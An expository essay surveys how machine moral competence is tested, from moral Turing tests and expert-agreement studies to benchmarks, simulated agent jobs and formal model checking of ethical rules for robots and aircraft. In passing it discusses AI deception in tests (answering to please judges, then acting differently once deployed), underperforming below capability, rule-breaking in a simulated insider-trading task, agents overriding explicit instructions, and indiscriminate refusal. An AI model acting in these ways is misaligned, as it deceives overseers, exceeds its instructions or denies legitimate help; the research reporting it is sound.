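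Judges did prefer the later model's answers to human ones in personal dilemmas, but this may have had little to do with its reasoning. The agreement score combined the verdict with the reason, and this model endorsed the harmful act less often than people did. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will match judges' verdicts more often than a randomly chosen person does. If 70% of people reject pushing the man, a model that always rejects it matches 70% of judges. A randomly chosen person matches a randomly chosen judge only when both reject it or both accept it, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In general, if a share *q* of people hold the majority view, the model's advantage is (2*q* − 1)(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever people are divided unevenly.

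### Bringing in the experts

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped develop the medicine robot, used ethicists as judges. Their program GenEth, described in 2014, learns ethical principles from cases it works through with an ethicist. To check those principles, they proposed an ethical Turing test, in which researchers count how often the program chooses the action that ethicists consider best in a dilemma. The program does not have to pass for a person in this test.

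Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, including medication reminders and driving. The program's answers matched theirs in 123 of 140 comparisons (88%). Without the project's own ethicist, agreement would still be at least about 85%. A more serious limitation is that around 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, so the test partly measured memory.

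All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and most agreed with it on each of the other 11. This means two randomly chosen ethicists would have agreed with each other on only about 80% of the questions. The program matched the experts better than they matched one another because it sided with the majority every time. That is an achievement for a principle meant to capture expert consensus, but it doesn't mean the program understood ethics better than any of the ethicists did.

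Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had members of the public judge the moral reasoning of an expert and a language model. The expert was the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in The New York Times. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), participants rated the moral reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly above that of both Appiah and a representative sample of Americans for morality, trustworthiness and correctness.

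The ratings measure only perceived expertise, as the title indicates. People usually consult an expert because they can't work out the answer themselves, and someone who could reliably tell which of two moral advisers was better would have less need of either. The ratings are good evidence that people will find a model's advice persuasive, which is concerning if the advice is bad. To learn whether the model's advice is as good as Appiah's, researchers would at least need other ethicists to mark both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

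### Arnold and Scheutz's objections

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, rejected the test before language models made it easy to run. They argue that imitation is the wrong basis for evaluating a machine, even when the test concerns actions for which someone could be held to account, because it leaves evaluators vulnerable to deception, inadequate reasoning, and moral performance below what the system could achieve.

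The later experiments support the objection about imitation. GPT-4 failed the original test even though judges preferred its answers, and spelling mistakes helped an older model avoid detection. The objection applies much less to the comparative test and the Andersons' version, because seeming human does not help a machine pass either one.

Deception could undermine all of these tests. Hardly anyone suspected that GPT-4 was a machine until the researchers mentioned a chatbot, even though nobody had instructed it to pose as a person. In a comparative test, a dishonest agent could give answers that judges like, without hiding that it is a machine, and then act differently once deployed. Comparing records of conduct instead of answers makes this harder, but a manufacturer could still choose the records that make its robot look good.

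The objection about reasoning is also strong, because the judges who called GPT-4's answers more rational were rating a paragraph, which may not show how the model reached its verdict. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that their results show moral intelligence, and point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral transgressions from breaches of convention. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, hold that a moral agent must do the right thing for the appropriate reasons and by the appropriate means, and they reject any single pass-or-fail test of moral agency. Stahl goes further and argues that computers, at least those of 2004, cannot understand the meaning of the data they process.

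Hidden weaknesses in reasoning are a concern even for those who reject Stahl's view of meaning. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models generally outperformed non-experts on standard moral scenarios, but when the scenarios were new and contained irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the morally relevant facts. The ten short acts in the Aharoni experiment could not have exposed that weakness.

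A machine can pass a comparative test while performing below its capabilities, because machines can do some things better than people. A tired nurse may forget which patient has already refused twice. A robot with a complete log should be able to avoid this, but it could make the mistake as often as the nurse does and still pass. The experiments don't show how often systems underperform in this way, because none of them measured how much better the models could have done.

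The moral Turing test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense*. One argument for it is that we also judge other people by their words and deeds, without inspecting their brains. But we know a lot about which abilities go together in people. Someone who talks sensibly about a patient's right to refuse will probably notice if she is clutching her chest. A machine may have the first ability without the second, so good conversation is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Arnold and Scheutz prefer to verify systems designed to represent their norms explicitly and reason from them in ways that people can inspect.

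### What agreement is good for

Verification still needs a specification, and human judges can help decide whether that specification is right. Suppose nurses and patients review a hundred refusals that are new to the care robot and, without seeing its choices, say when they would want it to tell the nurse. If the robot's decisions mostly match theirs, that is useful evidence that its threshold is acceptable to the people who have to live with it. It also shows that the robot does not make gross errors on ordinary cases, at least of the kinds reviewed.

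An agreement rate is an average and can hide serious failures, so evaluators need to read the cases in which the robot and the nurses disagreed. The robot may have been right in some of them, perhaps because it accounted for an earlier dose that the nurses had overlooked.

A high correlation can also hide differences between a model's moral judgments and people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* recounts an earlier study in which people's moral ratings and GPT-3.5's had a correlation of 0.95. The two sets of ratings rose and fell together almost perfectly, but they could still have differed in level. If a model rated every act two points more acceptable than people did, the correlation would be 1, but a robot that used the model's ratings and intervened only below a certain rating would intervene too seldom. The paper also reports that people's and models' answers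 diverged when small changes in wording greatly altered a scenario's meaning. Agreement on familiar scenarios is therefore an unreliable guide to agreement on new ones, even when the new ones are worded similarly.

Agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that the judges share. If the nurses on a ward habitually underestimate the pain of patients who complain quietly, a robot that has learned to agree with them will also leave those patients waiting, and this will raise its score.

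## Moral competence and the tests that look for it

A robot can agree with the nurses most of the time without responding to anything the nurses considered. For example, a robot that reports refusals only by patients over sixty would have a good record on many wards, because younger patients are seldom in danger, but it would fail to report a thirty-year-old who refused insulin.

Moral performance means producing morally acceptable outputs for any reason, while moral competence means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations, such as how much harm a patient risks and whether she can decide for herself. Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, applied this distinction to language models in *Nature* in February 2026. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explains in UAB Reporter (2026) that researchers had begun to credit models with moral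 expertise because people liked their advice. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it. Haas and colleagues want tests for competence because it is probably the best evidence that good performance will hold up at scale.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated knowledge of a language from its use on particular occasions. Inferring the knowledge from the use is risky with a language model.

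### Why good answers are weak evidence

Haas and colleagues give three reasons for this. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case. That data includes most published moral dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them. Testers therefore need new cases, preferably ones in which the familiar answer is wrong. One example in the *Nature* paper, which is unlikely to have a ready-made answer, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

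Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations bear on a case at once and their importance depends on context. May's example is lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party. A competent agent has to take the party into account and ignore irrelevant details, such as whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Models can also respond to things that have nothing to do with the situation. In one study that Haas and colleagues cite, some models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

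May describes the third problem, pluralism, as the variation of moral norms between cultures and areas of life, which no test can remove, and the *Nature* paper suggests a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues instead describe pluralism as a feature of the models, which can answer from many incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable perspective of their own. A care robot could reasonably tell families more in one country than in another, but it would be unreasonable for it to switch between those policies on a single ward because someone phrased a question differently.

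### Changing one detail at a time

Testers can separate competence from performance by changing a single detail of a case and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose three robots must each respond when a competent adult refuses a dose. One always waits, another tells the nurse whenever anything departs from the usual routine, and the third decides based on how much danger the patient is in.

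| Case | Always waits | Reacts to anything unusual | Goes by the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins on the usual blue tray | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Vitamins on a red tray | Waits | Tells the nurse | Waits |
| Insulin on the usual blue tray | Waits | Tells the nurse | Tells the nurse |

All three robots perform well in the opening case, so it does not distinguish between them. Changing the colour of the tray exposes the robot that reacts to anything unusual, and changing the medicine exposes the one that always waits. A test needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, because a robot that never responded to anything would get full marks if every change were irrelevant, and one that responded to everything would do well if every change were relevant.

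Scoring vitamin and insulin cases in pairs reveals that the robot that always waits cannot tell the two kinds apart. It gets half of the individual cases right, but never both cases in a pair.

The method also avoids some of the disagreement that makes ethics benchmarks hard to build. People who disagree about when to call the nurse can still agree that the colour of a tray should not affect the decision. They need to know the setting, however, because the colour is relevant if the home uses red trays for urgent medicines.

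The experiment on absurd and unjust rules that Lazar describes made a relevant change of this kind. GPT models refused requests at much the same rate whether or not the rule deserved compliance. xAI's Grok models were just as undiscriminating in the opposite direction, and helped with many requests they should have refused. A test that included only the bad rules would have made Grok look more competent than GPT.

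### Relevant facts buried in detail

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five skills:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- judging how important each one is
- giving reasons why they matter
- combining those reasons into a conclusion
- recognising what further information is needed.

In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public analysed 12 vignettes (short written scenarios) from published studies. The researchers picked the best human answer to each vignette. Then 590 raters compared pairs of answers without knowing their source and chose the better one for each skill.

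The Bradley–Terry statistical model turned these choices into a score, β, for each source, with the public's score set at zero. A rater's chance of preferring a model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−β</sup>). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which gives a chance of 58%. It significantly outscored the public on four of the five skills, and no model did significantly worse than the public on any of them.

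For the second experiment, the researchers wanted scenarios that the models could not have seen and that did not signal which facts were morally relevant. They took stories from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded language, and asked a moral philosopher to choose the best 12. These scenarios mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 new raters judged the pairs. The table converts the published scores for identifying relevant features into percentages.

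| Model | Chance of beating the public, published vignettes | Chance of beating the public, new vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than the public at judging the importance of features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The weakness was therefore in noticing which details mattered, and in a tidy vignette the writer has already selected those details.

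Kilov and colleagues call the reversal striking, but even the weakest model would have won about four comparisons in ten. The cause is also uncertain, because the two experiments differed in their stories, human answers and raters as well as in the irrelevant details. A cleaner test would have used the same stories with and without those details. Choosing the best human answers also set a higher standard than a typical person's answer would.

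The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five skills. Perhaps these everyday cases required no special training, or perhaps the raters could not recognise expert analysis. Around 73% of raters agreed with the majority on a typical comparison, which is not far above the average of about 62% expected if a group of ten chose at random.

### Newer models and more noise

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The group's closest follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), tests eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and replaces the 12 stories with 1,000 generated cases called MORPH-1K. The cases range from family life to the treatment of outsiders and involve concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

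Each model listed the morally relevant features of every case, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant details, placed an emotional but unrelated story before the case, or inserted an unrelated chat. Two experts checked a sample of the added details and agreed almost completely that they were irrelevant.

To compare the lists without a human or AI judge, the researchers used a program that represents a text's meaning as numbers and measured how similar the features were. They matched each feature with the most similar one in the other list and averaged the results. Lists from unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. With the noise added, the eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while a much weaker model often fell to about the level of unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their overall content.

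This is much better evidence than 12 stories could provide, and it suggests that irrelevant material distracts newer models less. But an average over features can hide the omission of the one that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case and, when the noise is added, drops the fact that the patient is diabetic. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the missing one's best match is 0.61, the average falls only to 0.835, well within the range that counted as stable.

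The study also made only irrelevant changes. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by producing the same generic list for every case. The comparison with unrelated cases partly rules this out, since such a model would have scored just as highly on those cases. But a model could still pass by listing the main facts of each story, whether or not they matter morally.

Lazar concludes that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features in written cases. The published experiments support this only for members of the public and tidy vignettes. The first experiment included no philosophers. In the second, no model significantly beat the public at this skill, and the 2026 study did not compare models with humans. Lazar acknowledges that the new test may not be hard enough to reveal differences between strong models.

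Noticing the same features does not guarantee reaching the same verdict, either. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that the study that supplied the emotional stories found the stories could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A model might list a patient's diabetes with or without a sad story, yet give it less weight after reading one.

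### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* tests whether a model's reasoning covers what experts think it should. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote scoring rubrics for 1,000 scenarios. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. In about 59% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide what to do itself.

The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). The score is in effect the share of the total weight that a response earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones. If a patient refuses a dose of medicine, for example, a short rubric might give a weight of +3 to considering the risk of harm, +2 to asking why she refused, and −3 to proposing to hide the medicine in her food. A response that considered the risk and didn't propose hiding the medicine, but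 never asked why she refused, would earn 6 of the 8 points, or 75%.

This approach allows for more than one acceptable conclusion. To check this, experts wrote good essays defending opposite conclusions on 30 scenarios. The two groups of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, with no significant difference.

A language model checks which criteria a response has met, and it makes mistakes. Its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy out of 100, was about 76 for the kind of response it graded least accurately.

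The benchmark mainly scored the intermediate reasoning that models write before answering, although this text may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The 2025 models tested satisfied roughly four-fifths of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations against one another. Someone who checked only for harmful advice would have missed this weakness.

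### What a small model can do

Zhu and Lazar argue that these results underrate the models because the experts wrote rubrics while the models wrote open-ended answers, and no sensible answer mentions every consideration that might matter. So they had models write rubrics too. On 100 scenarios, they measured how much of each expert rubric the model's rubric covered, and compared this with the score of the model's open-ended answer.

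| Model | Expert rubric captured by the model's own rubric | Score of its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The frontier models, in the top three rows, captured about 84% to 89% of the experts' considerations. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify what matters in a moral case, and that the open-ended format had not revealed this ability.

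That conclusion is less impressive given the bottom row. LLaMA 3.2 3B has three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is tiny by current standards. It still captured 81%, and LLaMA 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that small models also have a great deal of moral knowledge. They may be right, but the task may also be easy to do well without examining the case closely. Harm, consent, honesty and the interests of everyone affected are relevant to most dilemmas, so a long list of such points will match many of an expert's criteria.

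One could test this by taking a rubric that a model wrote for a different dilemma and marking it against the expert's criteria for this one. If it captured 75% of them, a score of 81% would be little evidence that the model had attended to the case at hand. Zhu and Lazar's interpretation would be much stronger if it captured only 30%.

Their other main result has the same weakness. They judged that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules, and had two AI models make them more general. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, since they required a particular wording or combined several points. But general criteria are also easier to meet without careful thought. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the revised test hardly separates a small model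 from a frontier one.

The models' rubrics also contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts'. Many of these concerned how to write a good analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The models and experts contributed similar numbers of unique points about consequences, harms and benefits.

The low scores on open-ended answers don't clearly show incompetence, though. Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good. The experts' essays on the 30 scenarios provide a rough comparison, and the frontier models scored around 70%, well above the essays. But the essays were only about 500 words long, and longer answers have more chances to meet criteria.

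For an agent, the open-ended answers may be the better guide. When a patient pushes her medicine away, a care robot has to apply the right considerations without being asked to list 20 of them, and the small models were well behind on that task.

### Agents with a job to do

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested what models do when they act. They gave nine models three simulated jobs:

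- An agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
- A support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost.
- A financial company's agent can answer a customer's question about data directly, or only send a link to the privacy policy.

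The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each situation, which should not have affected the decisions. They also raised the stakes in five steps, for example from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. Other versions removed the dilemma by making everyone concerned agree on what the agent should do. Each model made 10,500 decisions.

Paraphrasing alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points at one level of stakes. For eight of the nine models, it made a difference of more than 50 points in at least one job. These are worst cases, not averages, but a customer should not receive the opposite treatment because of how a message is worded.

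The agents also responded to relevant changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, and in 2% when it would have taken half of the customer's monthly pension. In most combinations of model and job, behaviour either moved in one direction as the stakes rose or stayed about the same.

Removing the dilemma did not always produce the right action. In the financial job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured openness so strongly that it sometimes gave details even after the legal team had said they were wrong and the customer had asked for the link. It chose correctly in about 72% of these settled cases, while GPT-5.4 got all of them right, although its choices were erratic in the ambiguous ones.

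Libert and colleagues combine four measures into a score between 0 and 1. Stability (*S*) is high if paraphrases make little difference, and monotonicity (*M*) is high if behaviour does not swing back and forth as the stakes rise. Decisiveness (*D*) is high if the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same situation. The last measure, *P*, is 1 if the agent always chooses correctly in the settled cases and 0 if it does no better than chance. The overall score is the geometric mean, (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)<sup>1/4</sup>, so an agent that scores 0 on any one measure scores 0 overall.

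Success in one job was a poor guide to success in another, so an overseer who tested a model in only one could badly misjudge it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the financial questions.

A high score shows that an agent is coherent, but not that it is competent. Several models did very well on the chemical leak by going along with the engineer however high the stakes were. A response that never changes counts as perfectly monotonic, so the measure does not penalise an agent for ignoring how much harm a spill would do. Libert and colleagues present coherence as a minimum requirement and warn that training agents to maximise the score might make them rigid.

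They also conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that people can meaningfully align with human values. Three scripted dilemmas, all designed to have two defensible answers, are too little evidence for that. A small change in wording can easily change the choice of an agent that is almost evenly split between two options, and the researchers did not test whether the same paraphrases would sway people. The results do show that one run with one wording is nearly worthless as evidence of what an agent will do.

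Other features that should be morally irrelevant affect behaviour. Libert and colleagues cite research in which giving tools names that sound more harmless made models more likely to behave dangerously. They also tested models in a simulated insider-trading scenario while varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every setting.

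### From judging to acting

Lazar separates analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A person may have either without the other, as when a moral philosopher knows what to do but doesn't do it, or when someone who couldn't explain a moral principle is reliably kind. Nearly all the tests of language models measure analytical competence. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only two placed models in situations where their choices affected what happened next.

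Snoswell and colleagues state that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly. They cite, among other evidence, a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to manipulate into carrying them out when operating a web browser. Good behaviour in conversation may therefore not carry over to action, although the study covered deliberate attacks on older models, not ordinary use.

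Three models, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, appear in both MORPH-1K and the simulated jobs, which allows a rough comparison of the 2026 studies. All three listed much the same moral features with and without the noise, yet paraphrasing changed their actions by as much as 97, 86 and 55 percentage points respectively. This suggests that an agent can recognise moral features consistently and still act on them inconsistently. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two studies used different situations and different kinds of irrelevant change.

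A similar inconsistency appears even when models only state preferences. In an experiment Lazar describes, models ranked versions of an outcome from less to more worthwhile, and their rankings matched the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each version and an unrelated alternative. A model that ranks saving twenty people above saving ten should choose saving twenty over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses saving ten. The best models scored only 70% to 80% for this kind of consistency.

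A direct test would give an agent the same cases twice, asking for its judgment in one conversation and leaving it to act in another. Suppose it gets 90% right in each. If it fails the same cases both times, it probably acts badly because it does not recognise what is right, and better moral reasoning might help. If the failures never overlap, it judged correctly every time it acted badly, so its developers need to work on how its judgments affect its actions.

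Developers can strengthen that connection by building moral knowledge into how agents choose their actions. An overview by MINT Lab, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes a 2021 experiment in which Hendrycks and colleagues did this with agents that learned to play text adventure games. They used a language model's moral judgments to steer the agents away from actions the model classed as wrong, which reduced immoral behaviour by 39% without making the agents worse at the games.

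## Proving that an agent follows its ethical rules

Steering made the game-playing agents behave better, but it did not show that they would avoid any particular wrong. When an agent chooses its actions by explicit rules, a computer can sometimes check every decision the agent could make and prove that none breaks a given norm. The proof covers what the agent chooses given its beliefs, which may be false.

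### How model checking works

Most of this work uses BDI agents, named after their beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer supplies plans that specify what the agent does when it has certain beliefs and goals. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, picks a plan that applies and carries it out.

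Suppose a care robot has two plans and always uses the first one that applies:

1. If the battery is low, go and recharge.
2. If the patient has refused a dose and is close to harm, tell the nurse.

To check this robot, an engineer first needs a model of everything it could do. The engineer reduces the sensor readings to three yes-or-no beliefs about whether the battery is low, whether the patient has refused, and whether harm is near, so each update can produce any of eight combinations.

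The engineer then writes the required property in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and B means "the agent believes":

□(B refused ∧ B harm_near → ◇ told_nurse)

In words, whenever the robot believes that the patient has refused and that harm is near, it eventually tells the nurse.

Next, a program called a model checker runs the robot's program with one combination of beliefs after another. When it reaches a state it has already examined, it backtracks and tries a different combination. The search ends because the number of states is finite. It also covers runs that go on forever, since these must eventually repeat a state.

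In this case the model checker finds a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. If the battery reads low every time, the robot goes to recharge every time and never tells the nurse. A faulty battery gauge could cause this in practice, and a tester might never think to combine one with an urgent refusal. The engineer can put the second plan first and run the model checker again.

Some model checkers examine a simplified description of the agent, which may differ from the program that runs on the robot. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of Gwendolen, a BDI language whose model checker checks the code that will run. This is done before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

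### An aircraft that has to land

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied model checking to an agent that controls an uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that conform to the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or the current one isn't working, the agent requests alternatives from a separate planner. The planner labels each alternative with the ethical principles it might violate, such as "do not harm people". The agent compares the labels using an ethical policy, which is a set of principles ordered by how bad it is to violate them.

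Dennis and Fisher give an example in which the aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. There are four places to land:

- an empty field (E), which violates nothing
- an empty public road (R), which risks damage to property
- a field with overhead power lines (L), which also risks damage to property
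- a field with people in it (P), which risks harming them.

Not all four options will be available every time. There are 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 non-empty sets of available options, and the table shows where the aircraft lands for each.

| Landing place | Sets of available options | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | E, ER, EL, EP, ERL, ERP, ELP, ERLP | 8 |
| Road | R, RL, RP, RLP | 4 |
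| Field with power lines | L, LP | 2 |
| Field with people | P | 1 |

The aircraft lands among people only when it has no other option, because every alternative violates either nothing or a less serious principle.

Landing on the road and landing near the power lines both risk only property, so the four principles alone do not explain why the agent chooses the road. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a forerunner of the 2016 paper, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues break the tie by ranking more specific violations. Landing on the road risks damaging critical infrastructure (rank 4) and breaks the rule against flying below 500 feet (rank 2). Landing near the power lines does the same, and also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and damaging the aircraft (rank 1). The agent compares the most serious violations first and moves down the ranks until it finds a difference.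 The options tie at rank 4, and the agent chooses the road because only the landing near the power lines has a rank 3 violation. Hitting people has rank 5, so no number of lesser violations can outweigh it.

The table is short enough to check by hand, but the model checker establishes that the program follows it. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) describes a more general check that uses unnamed plans and tries every combination of violated principles. With four principles, there are 16 possible sets of violations for each plan, so two plans give 256 combinations. This check does not depend on the planner's output about roads and fields.

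The earlier paper also covers an aircraft with an intruder flying straight at it. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then tries a left turn, which breaks the rules, and if that fails it returns to base. The model checker covered both success and failure for each plan, exploring 54 states and taking 21 to 25 seconds per property. It confirmed that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated some principle, every untried plan violated a principle at least as serious.

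These results show only that the agent follows its policy, and a small mistake in the policy can be disastrous. In another scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left into some runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into an aircraft with people on board. The paper's text ranks a collision with the other aircraft as the worst violation, so the agent turns left. But the paper's program listing reverses the ranks, presumably by mistake. An agent that combined that listing with the paper's rule for comparing plans would hit the other aircraft and still pass a check that it always followed its policy.

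The policy also records only whether a plan risks violating a principle, not how likely the violation is or how much harm it would do. It treats a field with one person at the far edge the same as a crowded one. The aircraft would therefore choose near-certain damage to a power line over a tiny risk to that person, even if the line supplied a hospital.

### A robot under Asimov's laws

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tested the robot with Asimov's laws on real hardware as well as in a model checker. Two Nao robots walked around a small arena with one dangerous object and one safe one. One robot stood in for a human who didn't know which object was dangerous. About once a second, the other robot simulated each task it could choose and predicted how close the human would come to danger, how close it would get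 to its ordered destination, and how close it would come to danger itself. If every task left the human in danger, a planner added three points where the robot could step into the human's path.

When the human stood still and ordered the robot to walk to the dangerous object, the robot obeyed. When the human gave the same order while walking towards that object, the robot blocked the human's path and obeyed only once the human had stopped. The paper reports one demonstration of each situation, so most of the evidence that the robot follows its rules comes from the model checking.

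The main properties say that the robot breaks a lower law only to keep a higher one. Write *t*<sub>1</sub> ≺ *t*<sub>2</sub> when task 1 is preferable to task 2, with a subscript for the concern: the human's safety, the order, or the robot's own safety. The property for the third law is:

□(B current(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ *t*<sub>2</sub> ≺<sub>self</sub> *t*<sub>1</sub> → *t*<sub>1</sub> ≺<sub>order</sub> *t*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *t*<sub>1</sub> ≺<sub>human</sub> *t*<sub>2</sub>)

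If the robot chooses task 1 although task 2 would have kept it safer, task 1 must be better for following the order or for keeping the human safe. The property for the second law is similar, except that only the human's safety can excuse disobedience.

This version of the formula follows Dennis's later slides. The 2019 paper swaps the human's danger and the robot's danger. The misprinted formula is also true of the robot, because it applies only when the robot has chosen the task that is worse for the human, which never happens. A successful check is therefore weak evidence until someone has confirmed that the formula expresses the intended rule.

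### Why the search grows, and how it can find no winner

For each pair of tasks, a law can rank the first higher, rank the second higher or rank them equally. With two tasks, the three laws give 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 possible annotations. Three tasks form three pairs, so there are 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 possible annotations.

The robot also has tie-breaking rules about walking distance and waiting time, which enlarge the search. The two-task model had 1,192 states, and checking each property took less than a minute. Bremner and colleagues gave up on the three-task search after a week.

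Many of those annotations were impossible, such as those in which task 1 keeps the human safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. The researchers therefore restricted the model checker to transitive preferences, so that if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. This rules out 8 of the 27 ways in which a law can rank three tasks, leaving at most 19<sup>3</sup> = 6,859 annotations. The search then finished, but it covered 1,708,076 states and took about three days for each property.

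Without the assumption, the robot could also fail to choose a task. It selects a task only if that task beats every other one. In a cycle, each task loses to another, as with the three residents' majority votes. When the researchers used the model checker to try to prove that the robot eventually selects a task, it quickly found a counterexample.

A cycle can arise from a reasonable-looking design. Suppose a robot ignores differences of less than 10 centimetres in how far the human stays from danger, and three tasks have these results:

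| Task | Human's distance from danger | How well it follows the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | Worst |
| 2 | 0.92 m | Middle |
| 3 | 0.84 m | Best |

Tasks 1 and 2 count as equally safe, but task 2 follows the order better, so it beats task 1. Task 3 beats task 2 for the same reason. But task 1 beats task 3 because it keeps the human 16 centimetres further from danger. Each task loses to another, so the robot stands still while the human walks on.

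Bremner and colleagues' robot cannot produce such a cycle because it uses a fixed threshold. It treats all distances beyond 1.5 metres as equally safe and compares shorter distances exactly.

The model checker also covered only two or three tasks, whereas the robot in the experiments chose from five when the human was in danger. Five tasks form ten pairs, which would give 3<sup>30</sup> annotations, or about 200 trillion. A short argument by hand extends the proof to five tasks. The robot picks a task only if it is preferred to each of the others in a separate comparison, so what holds for two tasks holds for any number. If preferences are also transitive and the last tie-breaker always separates two tasks, one task must be preferred to all the others.

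### Conflicting rules

Asimov's laws have a fixed order, but priorities can also depend on the situation. Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a car with two moral rules. One limits it to 30 km/h on ice, and the other requires at least 80 km/h on a highway out of respect for other drivers. They use the term "ethical rule" for a rule that determines which moral rule has priority in which circumstances.

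Their method turns the moral rules and the priority into three requirements that an agent can always meet:

- The higher-priority rule holds whenever it applies.
- The lower-priority rule holds whenever the higher one doesn't apply.
- If both apply and some choice satisfies both, the agent makes such a choice.

If caution has priority, a car on an icy highway must stay below 30 km/h. No speed satisfies both rules, so the third requirement has no effect.

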